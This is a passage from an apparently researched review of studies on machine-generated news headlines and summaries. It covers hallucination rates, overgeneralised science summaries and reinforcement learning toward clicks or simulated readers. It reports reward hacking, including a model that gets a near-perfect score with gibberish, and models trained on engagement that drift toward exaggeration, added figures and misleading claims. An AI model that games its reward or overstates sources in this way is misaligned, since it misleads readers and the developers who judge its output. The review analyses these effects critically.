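Matsumaru and colleagues then tried to remove the unsupported headlines from the training data. They trained a classifier on the judges' labels to decide whether a text entails a headline. On unseen pairs, the English classifier was right 91.7% of the time and the Japanese one, trained on crowd workers' labels, 83.9%. They ran the classifiers over the full collections and discarded every pair classified as not entailed, which left 71% of the English pairs and 49% of the Japanese ones.

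Discarding so much data can make a model worse for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. To restore the original number of pairs, the researchers had a model write new headlines for the discarded texts and included these in the final model's training data.

The classifier judged 93.6% of the new model's English headlines to be entailed, up from 85.8%, and 96.3% of its Japanese headlines, up from 90.3%. These figures overstate the improvement a little, because the same classifier had chosen the training data. As a check, one person judged 109 headlines from the old model and 109 from the new one in each language. The number of truthful headlines rose from 84 to 93 in English and from 98 to 101 in Japanese. The English result is encouraging, but one person's judgement of so few headlines is weak evidence. The Japanese difference could easily be due to chance. ROUGE scores barely changed in English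 and fell by about 2.5 points in Japanese.

The retrained model mostly avoided errors by writing less. Its headline for the attack, "Suspected Muslim Militants Kill Five", is faithful but omits the location. For a story about divers searching for bodies under a collapsed bridge, the old model wrote "Federal report begins in Mississippi", although the report was two years old. The new model wrote "Divers Search Mississippi River for Bodies", which is more accurate and more informative.

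The researchers named another remedy, giving the model the full article, but in 2020 the longer input made training costly and risked worse headlines. Current language models can easily process a whole news article, but the problem remains for systems that receive only an alert or a headline.

### Seven kinds of error in generated headlines

*Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection*, a paper by Google researchers, annotates 11,469 machine-generated headlines in English, German, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The headlines came from NHNet, a model that Gu and colleagues had built to write headlines for groups of articles. The researchers sampled the articles in the same way as Shen and colleagues had for ExHalder, an earlier detector of headline hallucinations. They acknowledge that the output of one system is not very diverse.

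Two annotators who spoke the article's language first decided whether the article supported the headline, contradicted it, or did neither ("neutral"). They then marked every type of error that applied, from a list of seven that the researchers had developed with news experts. The paper gives an example of each type.

| Type | Generated headline | What the article reports |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: extra information | "Meghan McCain criticizes vaccine" | She drew criticism for comments about the vaccine rollout; her view of the vaccine is not given |
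| Neutral: missing information | "Comcast to increase internet fees" | Only heavy users in some north-eastern states will pay more |
| Neutral: off topic | "Meghan Markle holds Archie in South Africa" | She visited a girls' club to talk about sexual violence |
| Neutral: other | "School closings in danville" | One school in Marianna, Florida, is closing for the rest of the year |
| Contradiction: opinion as fact | "Apple to launch with iPad Air" | A new iPad Air is rumoured |
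| Contradiction: wrong number | "Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos sells $1.9 billion in shares" | He sold shares worth 3.1 billion dollars |
| Contradiction: other | "Auburn loss to Tulane" | Auburn beat Tulane 24–6 |

The Comcast headline exaggerates by making a price rise for some customers sound like a price rise for all, and the Apple headline does so by making a rumour sound like a plan. None of the seven headlines is sensational in tone. The scheme has no error type for tone, so a lurid word counts as an error only if it adds or changes a claim.

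About a third of the headlines were neutral or contradictory. The annotators marked more than one error type in 29% of the neutral headlines, 4.1% of the contradictory ones and 21% of the two groups together. These figures imply that roughly two-thirds of the faulty headlines were neutral and one-third contradictory, so NHNet more often added something unsupported or left out an important limit than contradicted the article. The researchers suspected that annotators who found a contradiction tended to mark only the most serious one, so the 4.1% may be too low.

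The first two annotators agreed on the main label for 74.3% of the pairs. Two more annotators reviewed the rest, and the researchers kept the pairs that reached a majority. For the pairs with four annotators they report a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. This statistic corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each annotator had assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers usually call 0.66 substantial agreement, but trained journalists with a detailed guideline still initially disagreed about one headline in four.

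The researchers also tested whether programs could assign the labels, using 1,000 English pairs and 500 in each other language. The best was a 13-billion-parameter version of the language model mT5, which they had trained first on general entailment data and then on the annotated headlines together with the annotators' written explanations. It chose the correct label from the three main ones in 74.3% of cases. It scored 67.5 out of 100 for identifying the exact error types, on a measure that gives partial credit for partly correct sets of labels.

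The best model's accuracy of 74.3% is a modest result, because it is less than 11 points above what a program could apparently get by labelling every headline "supported". The weakest model in the comparison seems to have done this. It had an accuracy of 63.70% and a weighted F1 score of 49.57, where F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of cases it finds. Labelling every headline "supported" would give exactly these scores if 63.7% of the test headlines were supported.

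General-purpose language models given instructions and a few examples instead of training did no better. Google's PaLM 2 reached about 67% and OpenAI's GPT-4 about 66%. PaLM 2 was right on roughly 80% of the English headlines but only about half of the Spanish and German ones. Both models are long out of date, so these results mainly show how hard the labels were for models of 2023 and 2024.

### Overgeneralised summaries of scientific papers

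Large language models are trained on far more than pairs of headlines and opening sentences, but they still overstate what they summarise. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts, half from general science journals such as *Nature* and half from medical journals. The other 600 summarised 100 full medical articles. The summaries were longer than headlines, but the fault studied, a conclusion broader than the original's, also occurs in headlines.

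The researchers called a conclusion generalised if it described a whole category without any quantity (as in "parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense (which extends it beyond the people studied), or recommended an action. They compared conclusions with the original text and did not check whether the broader ones were true or justified, so they measured faithfulness rather than factuality.

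In one trial, two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the doses, the 26-week duration and the placebo comparison, turning a specific result into a general claim about the drug.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many more of each model's 100 summaries had one. The first column is for a plain request to summarise, and the second for a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

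| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | – |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |

The warning against inaccuracies made the summaries worse for every model that got it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that the warning changed the style or length of the summaries. An editor can't assume that telling a model to be accurate helps.

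Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to be worse. The table supports this for ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. The pattern is less clear for the others, because DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo on the plain request. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the trend may not have continued.

With the simple request, about four and a half times as many of LLaMA 3.3's summaries as abstracts contained a generalised conclusion (89 against 20). The paper reports that the summaries were about 39 times more likely to contain one, but this figure is easy to misread because it is a ratio of odds, adjusted for the test conditions.

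The researchers also compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. The experts' summaries of the 100 full articles were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts'. The experts are a demanding standard, because they have little reason to make a study sound exciting and write for readers who would notice an overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee note that press officers and marketing departments may overgeneralise more, and the German medical headlines that Buhse and colleagues graded suggest that headline writers do too.

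These results are hard to apply to headlines, mainly because of how the paper defines a generalised conclusion. For the four older models, the paper breaks the results down by type of change. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed the past tense to the present. Tense seems to have decided almost every case, although many of the same summaries probably also broadened the claim in other ways. Some of these changes are slight. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a type of irregular heartbeat, and the summary said that it "does not significantly increase" them. Headlines conventionally describe past events in the present tense, so this rule would count nearly every headline about a study as overgeneralised.

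Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human feedback is part of the cause. People who rate a model's answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones to careful ones, and the model learns to produce them. If so, exaggeration in chat models has a different source than in the older headline generators, which learned to guess missing details. Removing unsupported headlines from the training data would then not be enough to prevent it.

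The odds of a generalised conclusion were also 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable word, and at 0 the model almost always picks the most probable one. Most people use chat apps that don't let them change this setting, but a publisher that runs its own headline generator usually can.

Language models can also introduce errors when making only a small change of style. In *Headlines You Won't Forget* (2026), models inserted pronouns into existing headlines, and crowd workers found inaccuracies in the rewritten headlines. A single pronoun can change who a headline seems to be about, as "your library" did in the invented example.

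### Why the rates cannot be compared

The two studies used different criteria, so their failure rates (7.2% for journalists' headlines in English, a third for NHNet's) do not show that the machine was almost five times worse. "Comcast to increase internet fees" counts as an error in Google's scheme because it leaves out that most customers are unaffected. Under the guideline that Matsumaru and colleagues used, judges checked only whether the text covers the facts in the headline. A judge could reasonably pass the Comcast headline, since the company is raising fees for some people.

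The studies also treat disagreement among judges differently. Matsumaru and colleagues counted a headline as entailed only if two of three judges said so, so split and unreadable pairs count as failures. The Google researchers dropped pairs without a majority. Dropping pairs can remove much of the data when judgements vary. To train their Japanese classifier, Matsumaru and colleagues had five crowd workers label each of 12,000 pairs and kept those on which at least four agreed on whether the text entailed the headline. This left 6,711 pairs, or 56%.

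Checking a text against known facts instead of a source article can produce a much lower hallucination rate. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) reviewed 983 news articles written by language models and found signs of factual hallucination in about 3%. Of all the articles, 0.75% contradicted known facts, and 2.25% contained a suspicious detail that reviewers could not trace to a source. Without a source article, a reviewer can catch only details that are publicly known to be false or look made up, and would probably accept "Comcast to increase internet fees." This makes the 3% hard to compare with NHNet's one third, although it looks very good for whole articles, which have far more room for error than a seven-word headline.

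The error rate also depends on whether sentences or whole summaries are counted. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) describes a method that splits each summary into sentences and labels each one as supported by the article, contradicted by it, or unverifiable from it. The summaries in its validation sample had about ten sentences each. If 2% of sentences were wrong, and the errors were spread at random, about 18% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one error. Headlines avoid this ambiguity because a headline is normally a single claim.

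A language model, GPT-5.5, did most of the labelling in that study, and its labels matched those of people on 94% of 880 sentences. Two human annotators agreed on 87% of the 269 sentences they both labelled, with a kappa of 0.67. By the formula above, they would have agreed on about 61% by chance, because most sentences presumably got the same label. Chance agreement depends on how common each label is, so raw agreement rates from different studies are no more comparable than error rates.

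Comparisons within a study are safer because the judges and rules stay the same. The rise from 70.3% to 92.8% when judges saw the whole Gigaword article is good evidence that the pairing was at fault, even if a stricter guideline would have lowered both numbers. The same goes for the gap between ChatGPT-4o and the medical experts who summarised the same articles. To find out whether today's headline generators are more faithful than journalists, researchers would need to have both write headlines for the same articles and have judges grade them without knowing who wrote which.

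## Experiments that train models to attract readers

Headline generators that imitate journalists learned to add details partly because researchers had cut the training articles short. Training a model to attract readers creates a different risk, because an overstated headline can score better than an accurate one. Researchers have run such experiments since at least 2019, scoring headlines by comments, clicks and the choices of simulated readers, but they have checked less thoroughly whether the headlines still match the articles.

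### How a reward for attention changes a headline

The training repeats three steps. The model generates a headline for an article, a scorer rates how attractive it is, and an update makes the model more likely to produce that headline if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning and call the score the reward. The reward may be a count of clicks, the output of a program that predicts popularity, or the choice of a language model acting as a reader.

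A common form of the update is the policy gradient. After the model has written headline $y$ for article $d$, its parameters $\theta$ change as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\bigl(R(y)-b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid d)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid d)$ is the probability that the model generates the headline, $R(y)$ is the reward, and $b$ is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, gives the direction to move the parameters to make the headline more likely, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

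Suppose that a model can write only two headlines for the invented library article, and that one parameter for each, $\theta_{\text{vote}}$ and $\theta_{\text{axes}}$, determines their probabilities:

$$\pi(\text{axes}) = \frac{e^{\theta_{\text{axes}}}}{e^{\theta_{\text{vote}}}+e^{\theta_{\text{axes}}}}$$

The probabilities and scores in the table are also invented.

| Headline | Starting probability | Attractiveness score | Score minus average |
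|---|---|---|---|
| Council to vote on closing two of nine libraries | 80% | 0.3 | −0.12 |
| Council axes town's libraries | 20% | 0.9 | +0.48 |

The average score is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. Suppose the model writes "Council axes town's libraries", which scores 0.48 above the average. The gradient is 0.8 for $\theta_{\text{axes}}$ and −0.8 for $\theta_{\text{vote}}$. With a learning rate of 1, $\theta_{\text{axes}}$ rises by 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.384 and $\theta_{\text{vote}}$ falls by the same amount. This single update raises the probability of the false headline from 20% to 35%.

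If the model writes the accurate headline instead, the false one still becomes more likely. The accurate headline scores 0.12 below average and the gradient is 0.2, so each parameter moves by 0.024, which raises the probability of the false headline from 20% to 20.8%. Averaged over both cases, the first update moves each parameter by 0.096. If every later update is also the average size for the current probabilities, the model writes the false headline 80% of the time after 11 updates.

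The article is the model's input, but the reward depends only on the headline, so the calculation would be the same if the council really had closed all nine libraries. A real model also uses the same parameters for every article, so an update that favours "axes" over "to vote on" here will make "axes" somewhat more likely in headlines about other councils.

Such a reward does not always lead to distortion. If the most attractive headline is also accurate, as with the crocodile that ate two sharks, training makes the accurate one more likely. The reward causes problems when a stronger or vaguer version attracts more people. The website Upworthy left a large record of which headlines attracted readers, because it ran A/B tests that showed different readers different headlines for the same story and compared the clicks. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News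 Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 headlines from these tests and found that negative wording and wording about group identity each added to a headline's effect. A model can use either without saying anything false, but a reward for clicks would also favour "fury" in the library headline, whether or not anyone is furious.

### Comment counts as a reward

Click counts are usually available only to the site that runs the headlines, so two early systems used readers' comments instead. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) set out to generate sensational Chinese headlines. They trained a small neural network to distinguish between Tencent News headlines that had drawn many comments and plain headlines that a summarisation model had written. They used the network's output, a number between 0 and 1, as the reward.

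The scorer was weak. It was right on 65% of 100 headlines that 11 people had labelled as sensational or not, compared with 50% for guessing. It may also have learned something other than sensationalism, because people wrote all its positive examples and a machine generated all its negative ones. The researchers also trained a scorer on a more natural comparison, between headlines with at least 28 comments and headlines with fewer than five, but it was right only 60% of the time.

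A model trained to maximize a weak scorer's ratings can produce text that scores well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. One of Xu and colleagues' models scored 0.99996 with a headline that translates as "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction".

To prevent this, the researchers mixed the reward with ordinary imitation of the existing headline, $y^*$:

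$$L = \bigl(1-\alpha(y^*)\bigr)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \alpha(y^*)\,L_{\text{MLE}}$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the penalty for a low reward, $L_{\text{MLE}}$ is the penalty for departing from the existing headline, and $\alpha(y^*)$ is that headline's sensationalism score. If the existing headline is sensational, the model mostly learns to imitate its style. If it is plain, the model mostly follows the reward and is freest to depart from the headline, even though plain headlines may well be more accurate. The researchers also left out training headlines that scored below 0.1, because including them produced unnatural phrases. Their generator could copy words from the article, which helps with names and figures but does not stop it from adding ones that the article does not contain.

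Ten annotators then judged headlines for 50 articles. They called the trained model's headlines sensational in 60.8% of their answers, compared with 42.6% for the same generator without the reward. Headlines written by people got 57.8%, so the training brought the model roughly to the level of the Chinese microbloggers whose texts it had learned from. Fluency hardly changed, at 79.4% compared with 80%.

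Xu and colleagues checked content only with ROUGE, the measure of shared words, and only against the existing headline. The trained model scored 30.8 on one version of ROUGE, slightly below the untrained model's 31.7, but ROUGE would miss most distortions of the article. For an article about black spots in photos from a Nikon camera, the untrained model wrote that the D600 "is reported to have black spots when taking photos". The trained model put "In Serious Trouble!" in front of that. Most of the words are the same, so the ROUGE score can stay high. Xu and colleagues described the addition as exaggerating, although the article gives it some support, since Nikon had refused to replace the cameras and officials were investigating.

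Other examples show bigger changes. "View: the trap of economic recovery in India" became "Will India become the next China?", and a headline saying a fund was ready became one about "a huge capital sum of 50 billion". The paper prints these headlines without their articles, so a reader cannot tell whether the 50 billion came from the article or the model. Xu and colleagues noted that their work raises ethical questions. Chen and colleagues later compared HonestBait with this system.

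Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020), in *Attractive or Faithful?*, tried harder to keep the content. Their English system first selects a sentence from the article and then rewrites it as a headline, so it starts from something the article says. It also looks up the most popular of several similar articles and favours sentences that share topics with that article's headline. The reward for a rewritten headline $h$ has two parts:

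$$r = \text{ROUGE-L}(h, H) + \text{pop}(h)$$

$H$ is the journalist's headline, and $\text{pop}(h)$ comes from a program trained to predict whether a *Daily Mail* headline drew more comments than the median. An addition that attracts readers can thus still raise the score if it only slightly reduces the word overlap with $H$. The popularity program was right about 65% of the time. It classed 24.5% of the journalists' headlines as attractive, against 34.5% for an earlier system that had no popularity reward and 44.1% for the new one. Because it rated real newspaper headlines below those of an ordinary summariser, the program is a doubtful guide to what readers want.

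However, the 73 users surveyed preferred the new system's headline in 236 of 374 comparisons (63.1%) and the earlier system's in the other 36.9%. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 71.03%, which appears to be the relative difference between those two shares.

Song and colleagues concluded that the new system's headlines remained faithful, because ROUGE fell only slightly and users found the two systems' headlines about equally relevant (77 votes against 74). But the users compared the headlines with a short human-written summary, not with the article, and judged only whether they were related, so a headline could be rated relevant and still be wrong. One of the new system's headlines reads "'Planet earth' is getting a sequel, says sweeping documentary", while the journalist's headline attributes the announcement to Netflix. The system made this error even though it copied about 95% of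 its words from the articles.

### Fine-tuning on Upworthy's tests

Upworthy's records let researchers use real clicks instead of comment counts. *LOLA* (2024) counts 17,681 tests that varied only the headline, with an average of 4.37 headlines each. Readers saw those headlines 277 million times and clicked 3.7 million times, or about 1.3% of the time. Because Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, a difference in clicks within a test is due to the headline or chance, not the story.

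A large difference in click rates between two headlines can be due to chance. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026), a slide presentation, compares two headlines about the death penalty. "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone" got 19 clicks from 3,017 views. The other, which said that the execution of innocent people was reason enough to end the death penalty and added "But This?", got 26 clicks from 2,974 views. Sudhir attributes the 38% higher click rate to framing, but if the two headlines were equally attractive, a gap this large would still appear in roughly one test in four. The pair does illustrate how rewarding clicks can teach a model to withhold information, since the losing headline states the cost of an execution and the winning one replaces it with a forward reference ("This").

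Sudhir's slides summarise a Yale study by Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, *From What Works to Why It Works*. The researchers fine-tuned a language model, meaning that they trained an existing model further, on Upworthy's results. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of texts without a separate scorer. For a winning headline $y_w$ and a losing headline $y_l$, its standard penalty is

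$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid d)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid d)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid d)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid d)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser than it was at the start. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it began. As with the policy gradient, the input tells the model what to write about, and only the clicks decide which headline was better.

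After standard fine-tuning, the word "shocking" appeared in 43.7% of the model's headlines, up from 0.7%. Hyperbole also increased. Sudhir's slides report that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common, that the model overused five words in particular, and that many rare words disappeared.

This probably happens because a stock word fits almost any story. A detail about the cost of executions helps with one headline, but "shocking" can be added to thousands, so even a small average gain in clicks adds up during training. Whether the word distorts a story depends on the article. Some Upworthy stories probably were shocking, but the stories alone cannot explain a jump from 0.7% to 43.7% on the same kind of material.

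The remedy in *From What Works to Why It Works* is to give the model explanations along with the results. It works in four steps:

1. A language model looks at a small batch of test results and proposes reasons why the winning headlines won.
2. The researchers test each proposed reason by its effect on the quality of generated headlines across the full training data.
3. A search picks the combination of reasons that works best.
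4. The model trains on the A/B results with those reasons included in its input.

The reasons include curiosity gaps, framing a story around a protagonist, and details that matter to the audience. The idea is that $\beta$ limits only how far the model moves from its starting point, while the list of reasons influences the direction. The model can then link a win to the text's protagonist, for example, and is less likely to link it to a word that appeared there by chance.

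Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines in 38% of cases and the standard fine-tuned model's in 31.5%, a modest but statistically clear advantage. The rest were presumably ties. Clickbait, hyperbole and the loss of vocabulary all decreased, although the method directly targeted none of them. The researchers also tried expert advice, explanations a language model gave without seeing the data, four other systems that generate hypotheses, and a direct penalty on clickbait, but none improved every outcome at once. The new method helped most when test data was scarce, and Sudhir's slides show much higher engagement with only a quarter of the tests.

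Neither the study's abstract nor Sudhir's slides list faithfulness to the article as an outcome. The researchers had collected the articles behind the headlines, so they could have compared the two. Fewer hyperbolic words probably mean fewer exaggerations, but some of the approved reasons could cause other problems. For instance, Mordecki and colleagues call a "curiosity gap" clickbait, and a model that has learned to give specific details may invent one when the article has none. Someone would have to grade both models' headlines against the articles to find out.

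The explanations can also be as shallow as the habit they are meant to replace. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), an AI system proposed that headlines with words such as "secret", "never told" and "shocking" are more likely to win. A model trained on that explanation would presumably learn to use such words. The Yale team's testing step is meant to remove such explanations, and the fall in clickbait suggests that it mostly did.

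*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* describes a method that doesn't retrain the headline generator. The method sorts past headlines into a few broad strategies and learns from reader engagement which strategy suits each article. It then samples headlines from the generator until one fits the chosen strategy. Because the generator is unchanged, this should prevent most gibberish like "message message pity". But the method can still make errors more common. Suppose that one in twenty of a generator's headlines overstates its article, and that most of these belong to a strategy that readers click on. The method would then choose that strategy far more often than one time in twenty. It does exclude strategies that are very rare for a given article, but it does this to keep its estimates reliable and limit the sampling it needs.

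### Posts written for simulated readers

Few publishers have records like Upworthy's, and testing on real readers is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* had GPT-4o-mini rate how engaging and how politically polarizing 13,508 *New York Times* articles were, and compared its ratings with people's for about 1,000 of them. The more engaging articles tended to be more polarizing, even among articles on similar topics. When the researchers trained a model only to make articles more engaging, its rewrites also became more polarizing. Adding a second objective for polarization largely prevented this but made the rewrites somewhat less engaging. The study examined the political slant of whole articles, not their accuracy. But it shows that training a model to attract readers can unintentionally change another property of the text,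 and that developers can limit the change if they measure it.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for false content more directly. They trained models to sell products, campaign for election and write social media posts about news articles. The last task is the closest to writing headlines, and its prompt asked for a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

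The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each training article, a model wrote two posts. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 readers, each with a short biography. Every reader commented on both posts and chose one to "like". In one method, the model trained only on the post the majority preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the readers' comments.

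The readers never saw the article. Like people who see only a headline, they could reward a post for sounding precise or dramatic but had no way to notice a wrong figure.

El and Zou measured what they call disinformation with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text. They asked GPT-4o whether each post introduced "numbers, statistics, or any quantitative claims" that its article did not explicitly contain. This test is much narrower than the word "disinformation" suggests, because it does not check for invented quotations, wrong names, a "may" changed to a "will", or intent to deceive. It could also flag a correct calculation, such as "seven libraries would stay open" in the invented example.

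In the paper's example, an article about a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta reports at least 78 deaths. The untrained model gave no figure. The model trained only on winning posts correctly wrote "at least 78", and the one trained with text feedback wrote 80. If readers like figures, training may lead a model to include more of them, and some will be wrong. This could raise the rate of false numbers even if each figure is no less likely to be correct.

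El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table shows the share of test posts that GPT-4o flagged for added numbers.

| Model and type of simulated reader | Before training | Trained on winning posts | Trained with text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
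| Llama, biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

The paper's most striking figure, "188.6% more disinformation", comes from the first row, where the rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. That is an increase of about 3 percentage points, from roughly 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The relative increase is large because the starting rate was so low. El and Zou kept the 188.6% figure in the abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, without giving the two rates.

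The same training lowered Llama's rate from 7.78% to 5.53%, though Llama still added numbers slightly more often than Qwen, whose rate had risen. The paper reports an average change of +71.1% for the readers with biographies, but this figure averages percentage changes, so Qwen's low starting rate has a large effect on it. The average rate was 4.7% before training and 5.2% after.

The result is weaker still with the second group of readers. Qwen again reached 4.79% with text feedback, but it started from 2.70%, a rise of 77%. The untrained model was the same in both experiments and its prompt did not mention any audience, so the difference between 1.66% and 2.70% probably comes from a fresh sample of posts. Llama's starting rate also differed by almost two points, and its decrease under text feedback nearly vanishes when measured from the lower rate. Across the whole table, the rate rose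 in three of the eight comparisons and fell in five. Yet all eight trained models won more than half of their contests against the untrained version, so a model evidently does not need to add more false numbers to please these readers. Qwen with text feedback won 57.5% of its contests, which is the "7.5% engagement boost" in the abstract.

The accuracy of the judge, GPT-4o, also matters when the rates are this low. People checked 20 of its verdicts on added numbers and agreed with 18. That is reasonable for a general check, but 20 verdicts are too few to rule out that GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2% of clean posts, which alone could account for Qwen's starting rate. A constant false-alarm rate would not explain why Qwen's rate rose, but it would make the relative increase hard to interpret.

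Simulated readers are cheap, let researchers repeat an experiment with a different audience, and can show that a certain kind of feedback is able to push a model towards unsupported claims, but they cannot show what real people would click. The paper's sample biographies are of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*, and one language model plays them all. El and Zou acknowledge that such an audience may simply prefer text in its own style, and that real users have outside knowledge and may punish a post they recognise as false.

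The paper's only comparison with real people concerns sales. In 925 choices between product descriptions, participants preferred the trained Llama model's version 56.2% of the time, close to its result with simulated customers. This is encouraging for the method, but comparing two descriptions of a smartwatch is different from scrolling through news, and the test did not measure whether participants noticed false claims. Real clicks are a more relevant check. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) shows language models pairs of Upworthy headlines and asks which one got the higher click rate. It also has a model write reader profiles from winning headlines, so the profiles reflect actual clicks rather than the plot of a film.

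No outside team appears to have published a replication of the social media result. A re-examination of a related claim, that training on human approval teaches models to mislead people, is a reason for caution. *Is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans* repeated one of the original experiments, in which models answered questions about stories. The original setup had shortened the stories so much that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. Without that information, a model can learn to be persuasive but not to be correct. With a newer model and several bugs fixed, the result reversed, and the training appeared to make the answers much more accurate. The re-examination covered only that one setting, and El and Zou's models did have the articles they wrote about. A headline generator that rewrites headlines without seeing the article is closer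 to the flawed setup.

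## Experiments that try to keep attractive headlines faithful

A reward for attracting attention doesn't measure whether a headline matches its article, so an obvious remedy is to add a second reward that does. Chen and colleagues did this in 2023 with HonestBait, a system that writes Chinese news headlines. Other researchers steer a model while it writes, have it check and revise a draft, or leave the decision to an editor.

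### HonestBait: learning from fake news

Chen and colleagues wanted more people to read verified news, meaning articles that correct a false story, but such articles tend to have dull headlines. The researchers did not want to train a model on clicks, because people often click on a headline for its subject and not its wording, and a model would learn little about writing from those clicks. In their example, "Flights cancelled as typhoon nears" was the most popular story on a day when a typhoon was coming.

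They turned to fake news because its writers set out to attract attention. In a preliminary study, people saw a fake and a real headline, unlabeled, and chose which they wanted to read further. Readers of Chinese preferred the fake headline in 39.75% of cases and the real one in 23.60%. In the rest, they chose both or neither. The gap was narrower in English, where readers preferred the fake headline in 34.57% of cases and the real one in 30.33%. The Chinese study paired each fake headline with one that corrected it, while the English study used ordinary news on similar topics, so part of the Chinese gap may be due to corrections being dull.

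Annotators then looked for forward references in 1,000 preferred and 1,000 rejected headlines. In Chinese, 73.48% of the preferred headlines had at least one, compared with 22.35% of the rejected ones. In English, the figures were 85.32% and 17.72%. However, the preferred headlines may also have been livelier in other ways, and the study did not show readers the same headline with and without a forward reference.

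To use forward reference without the false claims, the researchers assembled 7,930 pairs of headlines, with their articles, from a fake-news competition. Each pair has a fake headline and a verified one about the same event. Five annotators labelled the types of forward reference in every headline, and the researchers used these labels to train two classifiers. The first identifies the types of forward reference in a headline. The second takes a verified headline and predicts which types its fake counterpart used. This is harder, and the second classifier scored 0.65 out of 1 on a test set, compared with 0.91 for the first.

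### Three scores in one reward

HonestBait's generator reads a verified article and writes a headline, copying words from the article where that helps. Three scores between 0 and 1 then make up its reward:

$$R = R_{\text{fr}} + \alpha R_{\text{faith}} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{sen}}$$

$R_{\text{fr}}$ is high when the headline uses the types of forward reference that the second classifier recommends. $R_{\text{faith}}$ comes from a scorer that estimates whether the article entails the headline. $R_{\text{sen}}$ comes from a sensationalism scorer, which the researchers trained on 50,000 headlines from categories such as fashion and gossip. The sensationalism scorer's plain examples came from a summarisation model, so, like Xu and colleagues' scorer, it may partly have learned to distinguish human writing from machine writing.

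The weight $\alpha$ divides one point of the reward between faithfulness and sensationalism, and Chen and colleagues set it at 0.4. The forward-reference score can add another full point, so faithfulness contributes at most 0.4 of a possible 2 points.

Two headlines for the invented library article show how this weighting can affect the result. In this example, both have the same forward-reference score, so it cancels out. The table gives illustrative values for the other scorers.

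| Headline | Faithfulness | Sensationalism | Reward at α = 0.4 | Reward at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council to vote on closing two of nine libraries | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.625 |
| Council axes town's libraries | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

At HonestBait's own setting the false headline wins, even though the scorer has correctly rated it as much less faithful. The two rewards are equal when

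$$0.95\alpha + 0.3(1-\alpha) = 0.4\alpha + 0.8(1-\alpha)$$

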